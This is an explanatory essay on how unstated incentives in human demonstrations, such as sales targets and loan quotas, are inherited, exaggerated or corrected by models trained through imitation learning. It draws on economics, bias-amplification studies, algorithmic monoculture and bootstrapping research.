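# Imitation learning and the unstated incentives behind human demonstrations

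## How unstated incentives get into the data that models copy

Imitation learning trains a model to act as people did in recorded demonstrations, each of which pairs a human action with the situation in which the person took it. This suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can explain, such as calming an angry customer or judging whether a loan application is sound. It also exposes the model to everything that shaped the people's behavior, including pressures that nobody wrote down, so the records can contain behavior changed by an incentive without mentioning the incentive. For example, employees work differently when they have a sales target, as do police officers who have an arrest quota and programmers whose reviewers only check that the tests pass.

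A model trained on such records might reproduce the tendency, weaken it, or strengthen it. Researchers have defended three main positions: that models exaggerate what they copy, that they correct human lapses, and that much of the reported exaggeration comes from how studies compare models with people.

### Copying as prediction

The simplest kind of imitation learning, behavioral cloning, treats copying as a prediction problem. Write s for a situation and a for the action a person took in it. The training data are then a list of pairs, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on. In a loan office, s is the applicant's file and a is "approve" or "decline". The model has adjustable parameters, usually written θ, and for any situation it gives each possible action a probability, π(a | s; θ). Training searches for the θ that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, which in practice means maximizing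 a sum of logarithms over all the pairs:

Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Suppose that 100 files look identical to the model and that the officers approved 60 of them. If the model gives approval a probability p, the probability of the whole record is p⁶⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰. Its logarithm is 60 log p + 40 log(1 − p), and the slope of the logarithm, 60/p − 40/(1 − p), is zero at the maximum, p = 0.6. Among cases that the model cannot tell apart, the best-fitting model therefore gives each action a probability equal to how often people took it. The formula has no term for why the officers approved, so sixty approvals on the merits lead to the same p as forty on the merits and twenty to meet a target.

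In *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, Muni, Derman and colleagues point out that standard imitation methods assume the expert acts to maximize expected return and chooses based only on the present situation. They object, drawing on behavioral economics, that people are sensitive to risk and use past experience. Workplace incentives make both assumptions doubtful too. A loan officer who is eight approvals short of a target decides partly on the basis of the last two months, which are not in the applicant's file. The officer may also be competently maximizing a return, but that return is the officer's bonus rather than the bank's profit.

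### Paying for one thing and getting less of another

The management scholar Steven Kerr gave this problem its best-known name in the title of a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), gives a formal reason why it is so hard to avoid.

In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees only noisy measurements of the results. The wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate times each measurement. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task to maximize expected pay, minus the cost of the effort and a deduction for bearing risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study the case where the cost depends only on the total attention the worker spends. Suppose a bank can count the loans an officer closes but cannot measure how carefully the officer checks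 applicants. Moving an hour from checking to closing raises the officer's bonus without changing the cost of effort, so any bonus on closing, however small, draws attention away from checking. The case for rewarding one activity therefore gets weaker as the activities competing with it get harder to measure, and the best contract can be a flat wage even when the employer has good, objective measures of output.

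Their examples come from factories and schools. Piece rates can lead production workers to raise volume at the expense of quality or, if the employer monitors quality, to neglect the machines. Critics of paying teachers by test scores warned that teachers would drill what the tests cover instead of encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

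A tacit incentive is a reward or penalty that shaped the demonstrator's behavior but appears in neither the instructions nor the data. The worker may know about it, but the model has no access to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. A model trained on that publication's archive would get both writers' articles without their contracts. If the freelancer pads articles to earn more, the padding would look like house style.

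### A loan office with a quarterly target

A hypothetical bank branch receives 100 borderline loan applications a week, which a careful officer could reasonably decide either way. For the first nine weeks of a quarter, the officers approve 45% of them. In the last four weeks they approve 95%, because everyone at the branch knows that head office looks at loan volume when the quarter closes. No policy document mentions this. Over the thirteen weeks, the officers approve 405 + 380 = 785 of 1,300 applications, a pooled rate of about 60%.

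If they had kept to 45% throughout, they would have approved 585. The target accounts for the other 200, which raised the quarter's approval rate by about 15 percentage points. This is a bias, a systematic lean in decisions that goes in the same direction on average. Noise is the unsystematic variation between two officers who read the same file, or in one officer who reads it on a good day and a bad one. It makes individual decisions hard to predict but doesn't push the approval rate up or down.

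A model that approves about 60% of borderline applicants shows inheritance, because its lean matches the officers' 15 points. At 75% it would show amplification, a larger lean than theirs, and at 50% attenuation, a smaller one. This comparison assumes that the officers would approve 45% without the target. Officers who know that a push is coming might hold back early in the quarter, in which case the true figure is higher. A lean toward approval also doesn't prove that the extra loans were bad, which only repayment records could settle.

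"Beyond human levels" is the more slippery phrase, because the humans in question are several people with different habits and different workloads. Suppose three officers share the 1,300 cases like this:

| Officer | Borderline cases | Approved | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 700 | 476 | 68% |
| B | 300 | 165 | 55% |
| C | 300 | 144 | 48% |
| Branch | 1,300 | 785 | 60% |

The officers' approval rates average 57%, counting each officer once. The approval rate in the pooled data is 60%, because the most lenient officer, Officer A, also handles the most files. A model that approves 65% is more lenient than either average but less lenient than Officer A, who approves 68%. The comparison also depends on the period. A model that approves 80% every week exceeds each officer's rate for the quarter, but it is still less lenient than the branch in week thirteen.

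### Work records as training data

Firms already have the data for this kind of copying. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90% of US firms reported monitoring their workers in some way. Three quarters reported using monitoring tools to collect data on workers, and 90% of those gave workers no way to opt out. Firms once kept these records for oversight, but can now use them to fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The clearest case is customer service, where AI companies often ask a client for recordings of its top performers. The transcripts may be labeled with the call's duration and whether the speaker was a recognized top agent. An agent who knows that the company times calls has a reason to end them quickly, and a model trained to copy the agents with the shortest calls would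 learn to do the same, along with learning their skills.

The software company Vercel chose its model employee in a similar way. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Training AI on top performers creates ‘perverse incentive structure’*, its engineers shadowed the best salesperson for six weeks, documented every step and built an agent to do the same, after which Vercel cut a ten-person team to one human and a bot. This is copying by written procedure more than behavioral cloning, but both methods pick up the demonstrator's habits. Charlie Hannigan of the USC Marshall School of Business warned in the article that even the best performers have bad habits, and that a firm looking only at an aggregate measure may miss them. One could add that a salesperson who ranks first on a measure probably responds strongly to whatever it counts.

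In April 2026 Meta began a much broader effort, installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen, as Khaleej Times reported in *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta wanted to build agents that do office work on their own, and a memo told staff that they could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work". But the company was also pressing staff to use AI agents for coding and other tasks, even where this slowed them down in the short term, and it planned to lay off 10% of its workforce from May 20. A log of clicks would show an engineer handing a task to an agent, but not whether the engineer thought that was the quickest way to do it. Meta did promise to use the recordings only to train models and never to assess performance, which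 removes one obvious reason for employees to work differently while being recorded.

More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the program, and Meta halted it after an engineer found that the collected data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In September, Meta described the program as suspended, not cancelled. It has not said whether any of the data was used to train a model.

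Factories supply demonstrations too. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile plant in Karur, in southern India, where staff give workers head-worn cameras that record their hand movements for training robots. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons there for $90 a month, had worn one three times before NPR's reporter told her what it was for. Other workers know the purpose and sign up because the work pays by the hour. At a data company in the same town, employees film themselves screwing lids on and off bottles about 100 times, or chopping onions in a mock kitchen. Someone paid by the hour to chop onions in a mock kitchen may well chop differently from someone making dinner.

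### Knowing that a model will learn from you

Kirubakaran didn't know what the recording was for, so she had no reason to change how she packed aprons, which helped the robot's developers. Workers who do know may have a reason. In Cullen and colleagues' formal model, a firm and its workers bargain over wages in two periods. Whatever workers reveal about their craft in the first period goes into an AI system that lets the firm produce something in the second even if a job is vacant, which weakens each worker's bargaining position in the second period. The firm cannot see what a worker knows, so it cannot write a contract that demands all of it, and workers who understand the situation hold some back. As a result, output falls in the first period and the AI system is worse than it could have been.

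Their survey experiment suggests the same thing. In the 2025 draft, US workers who had watched a video explaining that AI systems can learn from workplace surveillance said they would be more likely to refuse monitoring and to leave their work undocumented. These workers were only stating their intentions and had nothing at stake. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports on a later version, in which the researchers offered 971 participants $10 for permission to use their past survey answers. Of those who had seen the explanation about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of those who had seen a video without it. Refusing to sell existing answers still doesn't show that people would work differently while being recorded.

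*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports a set of laboratory experiments using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people commonly reject low ones. In the first experiment, 213 people played 24 rounds as responders, with $10 to split and offers between $1 and $6, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group, and accepted fair offers at about the same rate.

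Those participants might have rejected unfair offers to get better offers for themselves later, so the second experiment added a group whose AI would play only against other people. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, at a rate not detectably different from that of people training an AI they would later face themselves. Both training groups also rejected somewhat more fair offers than the control group, mainly those of $4.

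*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the effect in all five of its experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. When participants returned to play again and learned that their answers would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before still rejected more.

Participants received 5% of the result of one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a bad offer cost them only a few cents, and people may be less principled when more is at stake. The cause of the effect in the 2023 experiments is also a little unclear. The training groups saw a picture of a webcam on every round and the control group did not, so some of the effect could come from a feeling of being watched. Kool acknowledged in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that participants may not have been thinking about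 the AI's future, and that the set-up may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair. The motive makes little difference to anyone who trains a model on the answers, because a perfect copy of these responders would reject low offers more often than the same people did when no one had mentioned AI training.

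## The case that imitators exaggerate what they copy

A perfect copy of those responders would lean exactly as far as they did. Researchers who expect copies to lean further start from the fact that people are inconsistent. Loan officers may give the same file different answers, but a model trained on their decisions usually gives it the same answer every time. Where the officers' answers were mixed, the model settles on the one they gave more often, so it follows their lean more consistently than they did.

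### How 60% becomes 100%

A model that fits the branch's records well gives each borderline file a 0.6 probability of approval. This only reproduces the officers' lean, but the bank still has to turn the probability into a decision. If it approved each borderline file at random with a 60% chance, its approval rate would match the officers'. Few banks would want this, because two identical applicants could get different answers. The usual alternative is a threshold rule, which approves a file if its probability is above a cut-off such as one half. With that cut-off, the bank approves every borderline file.

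Language models have a setting that covers the ground between these two methods. Temperature, written T, makes sampled outputs more varied when it is high and closer to the single likeliest output when it is low. With two options, the model picks the first with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At T = 1 the approval rate is p, or 60%. At T = 0.5 the formula squares both probabilities, giving 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. At T = 0.2 it raises them to the fifth power, giving 88%. As T approaches zero the rate approaches 100%, the same as under the threshold rule.

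A model trained on officers without the quarterly target would predict a 45% chance of approval, and under the threshold rule it would decline every file. The target therefore raises the approval rate by 15 points for the officers and by 100 points for the thresholded copy. When the copy samples at a temperature of 0.5, the target raises its approval rate by 29 points, from 40% to 69%, and at 0.2 by more than 60 points.

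This depends on how often the officers approved files before they had the target. If the target had raised approvals from 20% to 35%, a thresholded copy would decline every file with or without it, so the target would have no effect on the copy's decisions. The threshold rule exaggerates the more common decision, so it enlarges an incentive's effect only if the incentive changes which decision is more common.

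The jump to 100% also assumes that the model cannot tell one borderline file from another. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out what happens when it partly can. Suppose that the approved files and the declined files each follow a bell curve. Let D be the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, and p the share of files that the officers approved. The most accurate possible classifier then approves a share of

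1 − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), with β = −log(p/(1 − p))/D

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With p at 60%, the classifier approves about 62% of files when D is 2, 68% when D is 1, 80% when D is 0.5 and 95% when D is 0.25. The less the files reveal about the decision, the more the classifier falls back on the commoner answer. If the officers had approved exactly half, it would add no lean at any value of D.

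This classifier is already the most accurate one, so pulling it back toward 60% makes it less accurate. A bank that chooses its model by how often it matches the officers' decisions will therefore choose one that exaggerates them. A tacit incentive worsens the exaggeration. It raises the share of approvals, and it makes approved and declined files harder to tell apart because the files don't record the reason for the extra approvals.

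Leino and colleagues found another kind of exaggeration that does not improve accuracy. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a model through many small corrections, gives too much weight to weakly informative features when examples are scarce. If more of these features point toward approval than toward refusal, the errors add up to a bias toward approval, even if the training data contain equal numbers of approvals and refusals. Adding data or removing the weak features reduces this effect.

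### A lean of three points becomes fifteen

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested the idea on a task with known right answers. Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces blended a sad and a happy expression in known proportions, and exactly half of the arrays were more sad. Participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time. This bias of about three percentage points was small compared with their ordinary errors, as they were right in only 63% of cases.

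The researchers then trained a neural network on all 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad. The network classified 65.33% as more sad, about 15 percentage points too many.

For comparison, another 50 people looked at 100 arrays along with earlier participants' answers, then judged ten new arrays themselves. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not detectably different from the first group's rate. Glickman and Sharot point out that these people probably started with the same slight bias, so the comparison doesn't show how people would respond to a bias they didn't already have.

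The decisive control kept the lean in the labels at three points and changed only how noisy the labels were.

| Labels used for training | Share of labels that were correct | Lean in the labels | Lean in the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
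| Random labels, 53% of them "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

A lean of 50 points means that the network called every array sad. With random labels, it was like the bank's model with its identical files. Nothing in the pictures predicted the label, so "more sad" was always the slightly better guess. When the labels were clean, the pictures predicted nearly all of them, so the network rarely had to guess. The participants' answers were more predictable from the pictures than the random labels but less predictable than the clean ones.

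The network trained on people's answers was also right slightly more often than the people, 66% of the time compared with 63%. A firm that checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

The bias here came from a quirk of perception rather than an incentive, but the network learned only from the labels, and a small bonus for answering "more sad" could have produced the same labels. The more important limitation is that the network had to answer yes or no. If it had sampled its answers from well-fitted probabilities, its bias should have stayed close to three points.

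### People who work with the copy

Glickman and Sharot then had 50 new people work with the network. These participants first judged arrays alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could then change theirs. They did so in about a third of disagreements. The answers they gave before seeing the network's answer to that array also shifted toward "more sad", averaging 56.3% across the trials and reaching 61.44% in the last block.

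People who instead saw other people's answers changed their own in 11% of disagreements, and their first answers did not shift detectably. Part of the difference came from what participants believed about the source of the answers. They ended at 55.28% when the researchers presented the network as another person, and at 54.6% when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's.

A similar shift occurred with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When prompted for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing such pictures and 38% afterward.

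In a loan office, this could cause a single exaggeration to repeat. Officers who work beside a model that approves every borderline file may become more lenient themselves, and the bank could train its next model on their new decisions. The influence can also be good. In a separate task, people judged the direction of moving dots, and those who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate. They thought it had influenced them more than a biased algorithm had, although the two effects were equally large.

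### Hurried choices and the algorithms trained on them

Loan officers rushing to meet a target have less time for each file, and haste may itself bias their decisions. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Automating Automaticity* with 981 people who each chose four movies from a list of recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned the recommendations names that signaled race and gender, so movie quality could not explain a preference for recommenders from one's own group. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while the others had fifteen minutes and a less stressful clock.

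Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants. The researchers trained one ranking algorithm on each set of choices and tested both on the same people, whose choices were in neither training set. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

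A gap in rankings is hard to compare with a gap in percentage points, so this doesn't yet show that the algorithms were more biased than the choosers. A second experiment, with 753 white men, provides better evidence. Their preference for their own group was too small to detect, at 0.5 percentage points for those who were hurried and 0.8 for those who weren't. The algorithms trained on their choices still ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 and 1.9 places higher, respectively, and both gaps were statistically significant.

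Agan and colleagues attribute this to what an algorithm leaves out. A person's choice depends on the recommender's group, other features in the algorithm's data, and much that isn't in the data. The algorithm predicts the average choice for each combination of features in its data, which removes the variation caused by everything else.

Suppose own-group membership adds one percentage point to an item's chance of a click. The other features visible to the algorithm shift that chance with a standard deviation of one point, and everything it can't see shifts it with a standard deviation of five. If these two influences are bell-shaped and independent of each other and of group membership, a random own-group item has a higher chance of a click than a random out-group item about 56% of the time. The algorithm predicts from visible features alone, so it ranks the own-group item higher 76% of the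 time. If group membership were the only visible feature, it would rank every own-group item above every out-group item, however small the average difference.

The second experiment is weaker evidence than the face experiment. The men's measured preference was slightly smaller when they hurried, but the algorithm trained on their hurried choices had the larger gap. The algorithm may have picked up a chance pattern in a few thousand choices. An algorithm reproduces a chance pattern as consistently as a real one, so a statistically significant gap in its rankings doesn't prove that the choosers had the preference. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research used a safer description, that the algorithm had more "detectable" bias than the participants' responses.

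The researchers also audited Facebook. They asked 662 US users to share their screens, look at the first 60 items in their News Feed, and rate how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, the feed placed those by people of their own race 1.19 places higher. The researchers found no such difference in Facebook's friend suggestions, People You May Know, and ruled out one larger than 0.187 places.

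Users said they thought more about choosing friends than about reacting to posts, which fits the idea that hasty behavior produces more biased algorithms. Among 200 users in India, compared by religion instead of race, the gap in News Feed was 1.11 places. Friend suggestions again had no detectable gap, though the smaller sample could not rule out a moderate one.

Among the ten posts that a subset of US users most wanted to see, 44.7% came from their own group. That share rose to 50.5% among the first ten posts in their feed and 59.9% among the ten they had most recently reacted to or commented on. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty for out-group posts, because users favor their own group when choosing from a feed that is already tilted toward it.

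The audit compares the feed with what users said they wanted, not with the clicks that Facebook trained it on. It suggests that the feed leans further than users would like, but doesn't show whether it leans further than their clicks did. The two algorithms also differ in many ways besides how carefully people make the choices they are based on.

### When better predictions make discrimination worse

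In these experiments the algorithm's own output was biased. But Khan (2023), in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, argues that more precise predictions can by themselves increase discrimination, even if the algorithm is unbiased.

In Khan's model, every loan applicant has a true risk of default, which the lender can't observe. An algorithm predicts it, with random errors that average zero. A human officer sees the prediction, adds a penalty if the applicant belongs to a minority, and refuses the loan if the total is above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1, minority applicants in effect face a cut-off of 0.4. A minority applicant whose true risk is 0.45 ought to get the loan, but the officer will refuse it because of the penalty unless the algorithm happens to underestimate the risk, to 0.4 or less. Khan calls applicants who get a loan through such an error "saved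 by randomness".

If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a minority applicant with a risk of 0.45 gets the loan 40% of the time and an equally risky white applicant 60% of the time. If a better algorithm cuts the standard deviation to 0.05, the rates are 16% and 84%. With perfect predictions, the white applicant always gets the loan and the minority applicant never does. The officer is equally prejudiced in all three cases, but as the errors shrink, fewer minority applicants get approved by chance.

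For other applicants, greater precision can narrow the gap. At a true risk of 0.3, both applicants are below their cut-offs, and the gap shrinks from about 15 points to 2 as errors get smaller. Khan finds that gains and losses often cancel out across all applicants. Total discrimination is more likely to rise if many applicants have risks just below the cut-off, and it can fall if most are far from it. A large penalty and a noisy original method make either change bigger.

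Khan also assumes that officers don't adjust to the new algorithm, which is more plausible in the short run. The biased party here is the officer who makes the final decision, so Khan isn't modeling imitation. But a lender could produce the same effect by training a model that copies the officers' decisions, including the penalty, and assesses each file more consistently than they do.

### Ten lenders with one model

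Human inconsistency also protects people who can apply elsewhere. Suppose that each of ten lenders independently refuses a certain applicant 60% of the time. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. If all ten instead use the same model, trained to imitate their loan officers and applied with a threshold rule, it refuses the applicant every time. The model exaggerates the refusal rate at each lender from 60% to 100%, and raises the chance of being refused by all ten from 0.6% to 100%.

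Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied this kind of convergence, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. They proved that an algorithm can be more accurate for any one firm alone and still make the firms' decisions worse overall when they all use it, because independent methods together bring in more information.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure how much decision-makers' failures fall on the same people. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A result of 1 means no extra concentration. If ten lenders each refuse the same 60% of applicants, the result is about 99.

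Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data raises this number, using German credit records, among other data. They trained models for different prediction tasks, either on the same people or on separate samples. Models trained on the same people generally shared more of their failures, although their error rates were almost identical. Sharing a large pretrained model did not reliably have the same effect. On images, models trained from scratch on the same small dataset shared the most failures.

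Having lenders buy different models may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when chance would give a third. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if different companies had built them. The study also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.3% of applicants should get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since a weak candidate should rank low everywhere.

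In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) traced some of the agreement among language models to post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They had the raw and post-trained versions of ten models choose between pairs of invented job applicants. Post-training raised the share of applicants whom all the models rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. It also made the models 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. The share rejected by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

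Bone and colleagues could examine the intermediate training stages of only one model family. In that family, the bias against older applicants came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers and is close to behavioral cloning. The same stage improved the model's judgment of qualifications the most. The researchers did not measure how biased the example answers were, so the models may have inherited the age bias without exaggerating it.

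Human employers are less uniform. Bommasani and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant rejected by one of those firms had better chances at most other firms.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that this worry is overstated. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. An applicant rejected by one employer can still be hired by the next, which chooses from whoever is left. Sharing can even benefit applicants. In the market Peng and Garg (2023) modeled in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, more applicants got their first choice when all the employers used the same algorithm.

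Hedden and Raghavan concede that a shared algorithm excludes more people if each firm accepts everyone above a fixed score. But they object that, for hiring, this amounts to assuming that there are more jobs when firms use different algorithms. The objection is weaker for loans, because a bank can usually lend to one more applicant without turning another away. The example of the ten lenders therefore holds, but only if the lenders have enough money to lend and apply the same fixed cut-off.

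They also note that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes every decision. An examiner could quickly discover that a shared lending model approves every borderline file, but would still need to know that head office cared about quarter-end loan volume to trace this tendency to a target.

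## The case that imitators correct human lapses

The consistency that turns a 60% approval rate into 100% can also make a model better than the people it imitates. A tired officer may decline a sound application at the end of a long day. The files don't record tiredness, so a model trained on thousands of them doesn't learn to repeat the mistake. If most human error is noise of this kind, a model that copies only the predictable part of people's decisions should make better decisions than they do.

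### Formulas that copy clinicians

Psychologists tested this idea long before anyone trained a language model. In a method they called bootstrapping, they fitted a formula to a judge's decisions, then used the formula in place of the judge. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged how psychotic 861 psychiatric patients seemed, based on the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings.

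For each psychologist, he found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to choose the weights. He measured accuracy by the correlation with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The psychologists averaged 0.28 and their formulas 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologist they imitated. Even formulas fitted to a tenth of the cases beat the psychologists on the other nine-tenths in 72% of comparisons.

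The gain comes from consistency, as an equation for the judge's accuracy, r, makes clear:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's own ratings. G is the correlation between those two sums, so it measures how good the judge's weights are. In the last term, C measures any skill that a weighted sum misses, such as spotting a telling combination of scores.

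The formula's accuracy is G·Rₑ. For the average psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, so the formula's accuracy was 0.31. The first term of the psychologist's own accuracy is G·Rₑ·Rₛ, which was 0.24 because Rₛ was 0.77. The psychologists' extra skill added less than 0.05 to that. Replacing a judge with a formula therefore improves accuracy whenever inconsistency lowers the judge's accuracy by more than this extra skill raises it.

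G is the same for the judge and the formula, so a psychologist who gives too much weight to an irrelevant scale passes that error on to the formula. Goldberg quotes a warning from 1965 that a simulation of several judges removes their fluctuations and individual quirks but keeps any misconception they share. He also averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, which gave an accuracy of 0.35. A formula fitted to this average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise and left the formula little to correct.

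Later studies mostly agree with Goldberg. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) collected 52 judgment tasks, and the formulas were more accurate than the people in 42 of them. In one, Robyn Dawes's study of a graduate admissions committee, the formula raised the correlation with later faculty ratings by 0.06. The average gain across all tasks was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the estimate for experts was too imprecise to rule out no gain. Camerer's earlier review, *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, and an average gain of 0.07 does seem slight.

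But correlation cannot detect a consistent bias in one direction. If a psychologist rated every patient two steps more psychotic, the correlation with the diagnoses would stay the same. Goldberg's data couldn't contain such a shift, because the psychologists had to fit their ratings to a fixed bell-shaped distribution. Loan officers don't have to decline a fixed number of applications, so their decisions can shift this way. The bootstrapping studies are good evidence that a copy can rank cases better than the person it imitates, but they don't show whether a copy of a loan officer would approve too many loans.

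### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a much larger improvement in chess. They trained three models to predict the next move in game records from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. The models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, which makes a model choose its most likely move almost every time, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from.

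Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, plain imitation could not have outperformed the best player in the data. A model that fits the data perfectly makes each move as often as a player picked at random from the data would. Its expected result is therefore the average of the players' results, which cannot exceed the best of them.

Lowering the temperature changes this because it works like a majority vote. Suppose that 40% of players find the right move in a position and the rest divide evenly among three different blunders. A model blunders 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, as the players do, but almost always finds the right move at a temperature near zero. The same step made the bank approve every borderline file, but it helps here because the most common move is the right one.

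The improvement came mainly from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to compare the first model's moves at low temperature with its moves at a temperature of 1. On average, the low temperature raised its chance of winning from about 38% to 40%, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. That fits the idea of a weak player who plays reasonably well until one blunder.

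The third model did not exceed 1500, the top rating among its players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training data had too little variety. In the common positions they could check, adding stronger players made the moves less varied, which leaves less for a vote to correct. A vote also cannot correct a mistake that most players share.

Chess is also a favorable case because nearly every player in the data was trying to win, which is what the rating measures. At work, an unstated incentive may produce the most common behavior. If seven of ten salespeople oversell to meet a target, a majority vote discards the behavior of the three who don't.

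### When erratic recruiters are useful

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, put bias and noise into the same model to see when an algorithm corrects people and when it makes matters worse. A recruiter can interview one of two candidates. The better candidate would pass the interview with probability p₁ and the weaker one with probability p₀. The recruiter earns a reward r if the chosen candidate passes, but also gets a hidden benefit b from choosing the weaker type. A random shock η, which might come from the weather or a sports result, makes the better candidate more or less appealing that day. The recruiter chooses the better candidate only if

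r·p₁ + η > r·p₀ + b

Cowgill treats b as prejudice, but a tacit incentive would work the same way. For instance, the recruiter's boss might like to see hires from a particular university.

If p₁ = 0.6, p₀ = 0.2, r = 1 and b = 0.5, choosing the better candidate raises the expected reward by 0.4 but gives up a hidden benefit of 0.5, so the recruiter does it only when the shock exceeds 0.1. If the shocks follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the recruiter chooses the better candidate 31% of the time.

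An engineer then trains an algorithm on the records, which show every candidate and who passed, but not who got an interview. A candidate whom the recruiter ignored therefore looks the same as one who failed. The recorded success rate is 31% times 60%, or about 18.5%, for the better type and 69% times 20%, or about 13.8%, for the weaker type. The algorithm therefore learns to choose the better type every time, which raises the pass rate from 32% to 60%.

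If the shocks have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the recruiter chooses the better type 2.3% of the time. The better type's recorded success rate falls to 0.014, against 0.195 for the weaker type. The algorithm never chooses the better type, which amplifies the recruiter's tendency to pass it over.

In general, if q is how often the recruiter chooses the better type, the algorithm prefers that type when q·p₁ is greater than (1 − q)·p₀. This means that q must exceed p₀/(p₁ + p₀), which is 25% here and requires shocks with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Small differences around that point have large effects:

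| Standard deviation of shocks | Recruiter chooses the better type | Pass rate with the recruiter | Pass rate with the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2% | 21% | 20% |
| 0.14 | 24% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.16 | 27% | 31% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 31% | 32% | 60% |

The algorithm does the most harm when the noise is just below the sufficient level. When the noise is 0.14, the recruiter's erratic decisions are the good ones, and the algorithm discards them.

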